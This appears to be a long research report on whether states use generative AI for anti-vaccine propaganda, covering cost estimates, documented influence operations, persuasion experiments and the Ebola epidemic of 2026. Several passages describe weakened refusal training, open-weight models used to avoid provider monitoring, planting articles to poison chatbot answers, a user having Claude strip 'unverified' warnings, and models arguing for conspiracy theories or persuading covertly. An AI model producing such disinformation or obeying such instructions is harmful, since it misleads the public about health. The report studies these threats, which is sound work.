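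Account monitoring is the only safeguard that can recognise a campaign whose individual requests look harmless. Most requests are ordinary tasks, such as translating a paragraph, shortening a news story or writing code to schedule posts. Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered the commercial operations described earlier by looking at what groups of users did over time.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Hospitals like this because patients' records stay on site, but a propagandist's requests also never reach the developer, who therefore cannot filter them and has no account to monitor. The developer also cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users have found ways to weaken.

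That training was weak to begin with in many open-weight models. In the July 2026 test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied with 66.5% of the requests, Google's Gemma 4 31B with 78.3% and the three Ministral models with 88% to 91%. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested health claims specifically, on versions from early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model accessed through DeepSeek's own website, supported the claim in 49 of 50 cases within four attempts. The most resistant of the seven systems, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, did so in 35. Some of the claims were debatable, such as coffee being bad for the heart, so these rates overstate how readily the systems would write outright falsehoods. But the proprietary systems also did badly, which suggests that safeguards were weak generally in early 2025,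 not just in open-weight models.

One company's good safeguards don't stop a determined state, because it can use another company's model or run its own. They do stop some amateurs. They also push professionals towards open-weight models, which can be run without leaving a record with the developer. This makes it harder for the public to learn about their campaigns, since much of what is known about operations that use AI comes from companies reading their own customers' requests. Published cases therefore probably undercount campaigns that run on open-weight models.

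### What the saving amounts to

*How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the cost of writing posts by hand with the cost of having a worker check a model's drafts. If a worker earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, each handwritten post costs *w/L*. If the worker can check drafts α times as fast as writing posts, each check costs *w/(αL)*. The model adds a small charge *c* for each draft. If only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, each usable post costs (*c* + *w/(αL)*)/*p*.

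When *c* is very small, the model saves money if *p* is greater than 1/α. For example, if checking a draft is five times as fast as writing one, the operation breaks even when one draft in five is usable. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* gave the same threshold in 2023 and judged that models of the time could already meet it for some unsophisticated operations.

Suppose a campaign wants 10,000 short posts, and a worker can either write 10 an hour or check 50 AI drafts, half of which are usable. The low wage in this example is about $2 an hour, based on full-time work at the $340 a month that a former Fazze employee earned. The high wage is $20 an hour. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) assumes that a post is about 40 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that AI companies use to calculate charges. OpenAI then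 charged $0.00006 per token for its largest model, so a post cost $0.0024 to generate.

| Method | Hours of work | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write every post | 1,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| A model writes 20,000 drafts and people check them | 400 | $848 | $8,048 |
| A model posts all 20,000 drafts unchecked | 0 | $48 | $48 |

If its drafts are checked, the model saves nearly 60% at either wage. Its price hardly matters, since it accounts for only $48 of the $848. A free model would still leave $800 in wages, and one ten times as expensive would keep the total below $1,300. Models of that quality cost much less today, and a sponsor that runs an open-weight model for many campaigns pays little beyond electricity. Better drafts would save more than a cheaper model would. If nine in ten are usable, which seems realistic for a current model writing short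 posts, the cost at the low wage falls to about $470.

The large saving comes from not checking the model's output at all, which risks embarrassing mistakes. The estimate may also overstate the saving, because real operations often paste the same message into hundreds of accounts, which makes handwritten posts very cheap. But platforms can easily detect copied text. A model can give every account its own wording for a fraction of a cent, and this may be worth more to an operator than the saved wages.

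The comparison leaves out fake accounts, advertising and payments to influencers. Fazze offered Léo Grasset 2,000 euros to promote its claims. At the wage Fazze paid its own staff, the same sum would have bought about 10,000 posts written by people.

### Was content ever scarce?

Many researchers think that propagandists never lacked material. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2023 article, *Misinformation reloaded?*, whose subtitle calls fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown". On this view, there were already more false stories about vaccines than anyone could read, and campaigns are instead short of people who pay attention to them and trust them. Making false stories cheaper to produce would then change little.

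The campaigns described so far mostly support this. The KGB's story about AIDS grew from a single letter to a newspaper, while LKM's thousands of articles attracted little attention. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says it is still an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a real operation that produced more with AI and stayed as believable as before, but this doesn't show whether the operation influenced public opinion.

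The argument is weaker for some tasks than for others. Campaigns had plenty of English articles, but some may have had nobody who could write naturally in Tagalog or Hausa. Patient, one-to-one conversations may persuade people whom a post would not, but they were scarce in every language because each took a person's full attention. Speed could matter too. If a regulator announces a possible side effect in the morning, a campaign with a hundred tailored versions of the story by noon may reach undecided people before health officials have agreed on a statement. AI supplies what campaigns lacked in each of these cases, though they still need a way to reach their audience.

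Publishing a large volume of articles may also influence what chatbots say. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 web domains in 2024, according to Quelle and colleagues. Some researchers suspect that its purpose was to get pro-Kremlin claims into the data that chatbots learn from and use in their answers. Such a network would not need human readers of its own, because if a chatbot repeated its claims about a vaccine, they would reach people who had asked a question and were inclined to trust the reply.

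## Have states used generative AI against vaccines yet?

There is no publicly documented case of a state-sponsored campaign using generative AI to discourage vaccination, though a few cases come close. States do use generative AI in influence operations, and Russian outlets have continued to spread false stories about disease. None of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved vaccines or health.

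The closest case involves hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. In May 2026, after an outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, fake accounts spread videos and images that imitated Western news outlets and warned of a pandemic in Europe, though epidemiologists thought even an epidemic was unlikely. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Matryoshka bot network spreads disinfo about a looming hantavirus pandemic* attributes the posts to Matryoshka, a network that the monitoring group Antibot4Navalny tracks. Matryoshka has used generative AI before. Mosolova's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* describes a real King's College London video that someone had altered with an AI imitation of a professor's voice.

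It is not clear that AI produced the hantavirus fakes, and they exaggerated a disease instead of attacking a vaccine. Fear of infection might even make people more willing to get vaccinated. In a passage on Russian propaganda, *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak in the DRC and Uganda* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026) mentions other stories that connected hantavirus with COVID-19 vaccines, but it doesn't name who spread them. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) also recorded a claim that hantavirus was a side effect of the vaccines, without tracing it to a state. If someone showed that Matryoshka had made that claim with AI, it would be the first known case of a state using generative AI against vaccines.

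African Initiative has been linked to both AI content and attacks on health programmes, though apparently not in the same posts. In June 2025 Viginum connected the agency to a covert operation that aimed AI-generated material at French-speaking Africans. The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* reports that the operation attracted little attention and that its sites seemed to have been inactive since the previous December. According to Ujamaa Live's *France Uncovers AI-Powered Russian Influence Campaign in Africa*, many of the posts were about neutral subjects such as music and sport, apparently to gain credibility and traffic. Sites that gain readers this way could later publish vaccine scares, but there is no report that these sites did.

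Russian channels have also spread false claims about mpox in Africa. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, says that Kremlin-backed channels and pro-Russian influencers often used identical messages. This suggests that the accounts simply copied the text, since a language model could easily have worded each account's messages differently.

### What states use AI for

The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27% of them involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video, according to United24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows*. United24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, but the figures come from the EU. In Mali, where the propaganda was about the war rather than vaccines, researchers at the Timbuktu Institute found that Russia's Africa Corps used AI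 in a far more sophisticated way than the jihadists or separatists it was fighting, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

Much of the known state use of generative AI resembles routine office work. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users worked on material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor produced articles in Latin American Spanish, and an employee of a state-owned outlet generated captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television. In one state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to remove the warnings. The same instruction would make a rumour about a vaccine side effect read as fact. Anthropic could match only some of this output to published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views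 to text that went on air.

Three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude mainly for planning: the culture ministry agency that runs Iran's cultural attachés, and two propaganda bodies. Their staff produced operating manuals, fake personas and schedules for spreading messages, and adapted government intelligence bulletins for audiences in six languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND. An anti-vaccine campaign could falsely attribute claims to a medical journal in the same way.

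A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by the Wagner group, telling it to praise Russia and criticize France. The operator also had Claude draft contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic linked the operator to an influence unit that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. Anthropic found no sign that the station had broadcast a false story about a vaccine, though the station could carry one to people who have never used X.

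None of the following three cases reported by OpenAI concerned vaccines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "No Bell", an operation probably run from Russia that placed articles on African news sites. Many were published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate, but OpenAI could not find him in the university's records. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute.

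Anthropic and OpenAI rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. In Category One, a message stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but doesn't spread further. In Category Three, it spreads through several communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry it, and in Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it. An operation reaches Category Six if it prompts a government response or a call for violence.

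| Operation | What the AI produced | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| "No Bell", probably from Russia (OpenAI) | Articles and posts about African politics | African news sites, and a Facebook page with about 3,000 followers | Low Four |
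| Rybar, Russia (OpenAI) | Posts, comments and campaign proposals | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post in one batch | High Three |
| Three Iranian institutions (Anthropic) | Manuals, plans and posts in several languages | Paid promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels | Three |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (OpenAI) | Promotional posts, replies and logos | Telegram channels, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |

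The categories describe where a message has spread, not how many people read or believed it. OpenAI put another operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. A Category Three operation on Rybar's channels could reach far more people.

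The cases in the table also involve states to different degrees. Anthropic named the Iranian institutions and called the radio operation state-directed. OpenAI traced the Burke Institute accounts to Russia but did not say that the Russian government ran them.

The Rybar case is close to an experiment on what AI contributes. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 2,000 times as many views as the least-viewed, from an account with 827. Six tweets are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of the audience, but a gap that large is hard to explain by wording alone. A state that wanted to attack a vaccine would probably gain more from one popular account than from a better model.

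The best study of a state-linked operation before and after it adopted AI is *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues. They examined DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. After the change, the site more than doubled its daily output and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles published after the change about as persuasive as earlier ones.

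The study had no comparison site that didn't use AI. Hamas attacked Israel weeks after DCWeekly started using it, so some of the site's wider range of topics may reflect the news. The survey also showed articles to people who might never have visited the site, and it did not test health stories. I expect the increase in output to carry over to vaccines, since rewriting an article takes the same work whatever its subject. The result on persuasion may not carry over, because a reader with a sick child has more reason to check a claim than someone reading about Ukraine.

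### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

An Ebola epidemic in central Africa has given Russia an obvious opportunity to combine its AI operations with its attacks on Western health programmes. The Democratic Republic of Congo announced the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports 5,584 confirmed cases by 23 August, and its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 by 2 December, including 6,209 deaths.

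The early rumours were mostly local. A Congolese fact-checker, Ange Adihe Kasongo, told Nehring and Sittig that miners spoke of a disease brought by a "ghost coffin", or of a mine manager who had sacrificed people by injection to appease the earth. Such stories spread by word of mouth and WhatsApp before reaching public social media. By 25 May, TikTok videos in French were calling Ebola a political invention commissioned by President Félix Tshisekedi.

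WHO's monitors found distrust of the people handling the Ebola outbreak. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) records ordinary questions about symptoms, transmission and the origin of the disease. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026) reports that many people described the epidemic as "Ebola business", a way for politicians and health officials to attract money. Others resisted safe burials or recommended traditional remedies. In Kenya, people argued about isolation centres and alleged agreements with the United States. WHO attributes none of this to a foreign state, and people can suspect corruption without foreign influence.

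Public posts were calmer than private talk. Insecurity Insight's *Tracking Aid Narratives on Social Media* (2026) found no harmful information in the 819 public posts about Ebola that it reviewed in May. Over 400 of them came from the capital, Kinshasa, far from the outbreak. Insecurity Insight reports that comments rose by 33% in one week of June, mainly because an opposition politician, Martin Fayulu, had linked the national football team's World Cup performance to bad government. A researcher who only counted comments could have mistaken this rise for a disinformation campaign.

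American accounts also spread false claims from the day of WHO's declaration. Nehring and Sittig found health influencers, anti-vaccine activists, supplement sellers and AI-assisted conspiracy channels saying that Ebola came from a laboratory or that authorities were hiding a simple cure. The accounts seemed to be addressing other Americans, and none of their posts drew many views. Comments under international broadcasters' reports were worse, with anonymous users often claiming that the West was experimenting on Africans or that vaccines were more dangerous than the virus. A state could be behind some of these comments, but Nehring and Sittig give no evidence of it.

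Nehring and Sittig traced some material to Russian outlets, though it was milder than Russia's record would suggest. They saw no dominant Russian story about Ebola by late May, and Nehring, who found the KGB telegrams about AIDS, is well placed to recognise a revival of that campaign. Sputnik Africa mostly reported on Russian aid, though one of its podcasts discussed supposed American biological laboratories in Africa. TruthAfrica Monitor's *When Crises Become Narratives* describes the same laboratory story circulating alongside rumours of Western experiments and dangerous vaccines, but this overlap does not show that the same people started the story and the rumours.

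Russia spoke favourably about an Ebola vaccine because the vaccine was its own. On 20 May African Initiative cautiously promoted the idea of a Russian vaccine against this variant. The Gamaleya research centre in Moscow, which developed Sputnik V, said its existing Ebola vaccines probably offered protection, according to Amref (2026), an African health charity. Amref also describes anger in the outbreak zone that Western funders had neglected a virus known since 2007. Russia could use this real grievance both to sell a vaccine and to discredit a Western one.

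Attacks on health workers followed the early rumours, and in late November Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) reported that violence was slowing the response. Armed groups were fighting in eastern Congo long before the outbreak, so this sequence doesn't prove that rumours caused the attacks. Health workers were following up only 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. WHO lists several reasons, including insecurity, community fear, and poor transport and phone coverage. Much of the shortfall would probably have remained even without false claims.

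Vaccination began only in August, so the rumours of May and June could not have led anyone to refuse an Ebola vaccine then, though they may have made people more suspicious of a later offer. On 20 August, WHO and the African Union's health agency announced 20,000 doses of the Ervebo vaccine for a trial and 50,000 for health and other frontline workers. Ervebo is licensed for a different Ebola virus, and nobody yet knows whether it protects against Bundibugyo. Health workers who hesitate for that reason have understood the evidence correctly. With so few doses, low coverage would also be weak evidence of refusal.

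### Planting sources for chatbots

A state can also try to get its claims into chatbots' answers by planting articles online. A planted article may end up in a model's training data, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question. Search is faster because it requires no new training.

The Pravda network, which has published millions of articles, is the main suspect. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated them. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, found that only 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated a false claim and 8% referred to the network's sites. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since NewsGuard worded some of its questions as if the claim were true and used others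 to ask for an article promoting it.

Alyukov and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require the network to have manipulated the models. The chatbots tended to cite its sites on narrow questions that few reputable sources had covered. Researchers call these gaps data voids. They would make some vaccine questions much riskier than others. Thousands of reliable pages explain that vaccines do not cause autism, and current models consistently reject such familiar myths. A question in Lingala about whether Ervebo works against Bundibugyo would have far fewer good sources, and planted articles might fill much of the gap.

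In an experiment reported in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a small model's training text with AI-written vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The researchers altered the training text directly and did not plant the falsehoods on the open web. The experiment shows that a tiny share of bad text can have a measurable effect, but not that a state could achieve this with a commercial chatbot, because developers filter the text they collect and train models further before release.

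The International Burke Institute shows how much effort operators may put into making a source look reliable. Its website claimed to have famous experts, including Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author. One on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. OpenAI does not say that the site was meant for chatbots, but a chatbot might well treat it as a research institute. A fake medical institute could similarly mix genuine papers with a few false ones about a new vaccine.

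### Why the lack of a known case is weak evidence

Investigators see only part of what states do with AI, as one Chinese case illustrates. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI would have found none of this if the user had not turned to ChatGPT for help with editing.

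The published cases still give some evidence of how common vaccine operations are. Anthropic's report and OpenAI's reports of February and August describe 14 influence operations between them. If one in ten such operations concerned vaccines, there would be about a 23% chance (0.9 to the power of 14) that a random set of 14 included none. If one in five did, the chance would fall to about 4%. The 14 are not a random set, since the companies choose what to publish and several of the operations had no known state sponsor. But a state attacking vaccines with AI would be striking, so a company that found such a case would probably report it. Vaccines are therefore unlikely to be a frequent subject of the operations these companies detect, though they could easily be an occasional one.

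Health monitors such as WHO's analysts can see that a rumour is spreading, but they can rarely tell from a post who paid for it or whether an AI model wrote it. The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines stayed hidden from the public for about four years. On that timescale, a campaign that began in 2025 might not become public until 2029.

States may also have had little reason to run such a campaign. The competition to sell COVID-19 vaccines was largely over when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and no vaccine rollout since has offered comparable commercial or diplomatic benefits. If Gamaleya's Ebola vaccine competed with Ervebo for African buyers, Russia would again have the motive it had in 2021, and it could now use generative AI.

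## Can AI-written messages persuade people not to be vaccinated?

AI can probably persuade some undecided people to doubt a vaccine for a while, but nobody has shown that it can stop them from getting vaccinated. No published experiment appears to have had an AI argue against a real vaccine and then counted how many people got vaccinated. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI argued for vaccines, for conspiracy theories or about politics.

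These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: belief, attitude, intention and behavior. A mother may believe that a vaccine causes infertility, come to dislike the vaccine, say she will refuse it for her daughter, and then actually refuse it. Any of these can change without the next. She may believe the claim but fear the disease more, or she may intend to refuse the vaccine and then learn that the school requires it. Only vaccination itself affects who falls ill, but it is the hardest outcome to measure, so most experiments measure only beliefs, attitudes or intentions.

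### Experiments on health

In 2023 Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some written by real Twitter users and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, they scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising GPT-3's. The model's falsehoods were slightly more convincing, but participants still caught most of them. They were also looking for falsehoods, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap may be wider now. The experiment tested only whether people could recognise false claims, not whether those claims changed their views of a vaccine.

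Researchers rarely test whether anti-vaccine messages put people off a vaccine, because a successful experiment could leave some participants unprotected. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes an experiment that got around this problem by asking readers of an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory whether they would immunise an imaginary child. The paper concludes that, on average, misinformation has a small effect on people's intentions. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* notes that few studies have examined how AI-generated misinformation in particular affects people's thinking.

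Researchers therefore tend to test AI-written messages that favour vaccination. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, or the parents were unsure whether they had. Some parents saw no message, some read official health material, and the others spent at least three minutes talking to one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

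Right afterwards, the standard chatbot raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no message. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A version that gave short, chatty replies raised it by 0.33, and the official material by 0.53. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, though the trial could have missed a small increase, and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment.

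Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The same applies to disinformation, because a campaign could already show parents a well-written anti-vaccine page, and the relevant question is how much more a chatbot would achieve. In this trial, the chatbot achieved no more than the page did.

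A trial in China had almost the opposite pattern. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,671 parents of schoolgirls, mostly aged 12 to 15. About half of the parents could use a chatbot about the HPV vaccine for two weeks. During those weeks, 7.1% of them booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. Most had only booked, and 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the injection. The chatbot made no significant difference to parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine, but about three-quarters had been willing from the start. Parents asked the chatbot about eligibility, cost and appointments as well as side effects, and 49% of those with access to it later consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the others. The chatbot seems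 mainly to have helped willing parents to act.

The chatbots in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues failed to raise vaccination, but this is weak evidence that an anti-vaccine chatbot would fail to lower it. A parent who is persuaded to vaccinate must still make an appointment and perhaps pay for it, which takes more effort than doing nothing. Where a school or employer requires the vaccine, however, refusing it takes more effort than accepting it.

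### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on persuading people of falsehoods. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary GPT-4o changed belief by about as much in both directions, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference.

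Newer models were often more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Opus 4.6 may not argue as readily against a vaccine, since another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, refused every request for health disinformation in the tests described earlier.

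The models could persuade people without constantly making false claims. About 41% of Claude's claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude was more persuasive. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. The model could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Russian and Chinese outlets did with reports of deaths after vaccination.

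Some participants changed their minds very easily. One rated the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49, then at 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and at 10 after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. Swings like this suggest that some ratings reflected the last thing a person had heard more than a settled conviction. The participants were also undecided to begin with, so they probably resemble people who "wait and see" before a vaccination more than those who have firmly refused.

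Participants who came to believe a theory did not necessarily want to spread it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After Claude argued for the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by 24 points. A campaign that persuades people one at a time may therefore gain few volunteers to spread its message. However, nobody published these posts, and none of the experiments measured what people did about their health.

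### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a person. In the first three experiments, which covered ten British policy issues, participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

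Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win cash prizes. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

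The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

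This would help a campaign only where people are willing to read long replies. In a comment thread, where a reply may be two sentences long, an AI might persuade no better than a skilled person. The AI would still be much cheaper, and few campaigns have writers as skilled as world champions.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say. But giving away a few pence at the end of a chat is much easier than taking or refusing a vaccine weeks later, after talking to a partner or a doctor.

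### Single messages, personalisation and video

AI may be able to persuade people without a long conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each American participant already believed. In their second experiment, a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, a single message by 11.8, and an unrelated conversation by 1.4. After adjusting for participants' initial beliefs, the researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

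Participants had first explained what they believed and why, and the AI wrote that message in response. An account posting to strangers on social media does not have that information. The facts also mattered more than the style. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary conversations of the same experiment. A campaign against a new vaccine would have to invent its evidence or select it misleadingly, but the experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that many people would not notice.

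*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a social media feed. Its 1,265 participants rated political statements as true or false on a five-point scale, read three short responses and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only responses from other people, while the rest saw two from people and one from an AI, which used the news sources and style of argument it predicted the reader would prefer. Those who saw the AI's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. About 70% of the people who saw the AI's responses chose to follow it at least once.

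So one AI message can have an effect even when it competes with messages from other people. But the AI always argued for the truth and drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles, while the other participants had only their own knowledge. The experiment also had no group that saw an unpersonalised AI message, so it cannot show how much the personalisation added.

Other evidence suggests that personalisation adds little. The chatbot in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues addressed each parent's own main objection but did no better than material written for everyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites earlier research in which tailoring political messages to their readers also had modest effects. Answering the reasons a person has just given may work better than guessing them from age, sex or voting record,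 but these studies did not compare the two directly.

Researchers know much less about AI-generated video. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. A fake video of a patient collapsing after an injection might have a larger effect, because viewers could see it as evidence rather than an argument.

### How long the effects last

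Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months, sometimes within weeks. The table compares experiments with follow-up surveys. Each figure is the difference from a comparison group, such as people who received no message or discussed a neutral topic.

| What people saw | Effect right afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot in favour of HPV vaccination (Sehgal and colleagues) | Intention up 0.48 standard deviations | None detectable after 45 days |
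| Official HPV material (same trial) | Intention up 0.53 standard deviations | 0.17 after 45 days |
| Chatbot that praised social media (Velez and colleagues) | Attitude up 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| AI conversation about British policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Attitude up 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Conversation with a person about British policy (same experiments) | Attitude up 7.3 points | None detectable after 5 to 10 months |
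| AI appeal for a charity (same project) | Gift up 21 pence out of £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

How much this fading matters depends on when people have to decide. A mother who reads a frightening message the night before her daughter's appointment decides while the effect is strongest, but little of it may be left if the appointment is six months away. A campaign could therefore do more harm during a short vaccination drive, or in the days after news of a possible side effect, than by spreading the same messages over a year. A brief effect could also have lasting consequences if the mother cancels the appointment and never makes another.

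It is harder to study how long false beliefs last. Costello and colleagues were ethically bound to correct the AI's falsehoods and did so as soon as they had measured the effect, so nobody knows how long those participants would have kept believing the conspiracy theories.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

Researchers usually pay people to read the messages, and Velez and colleagues tested how much difference that makes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which an AI openly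 argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers counted only whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

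The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using it never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and began suggesting economic topics after five weeks. Using the covert version raised the share of people who received an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing its overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

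The arguments were also brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Extra exposure did not seem to increase their effect. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

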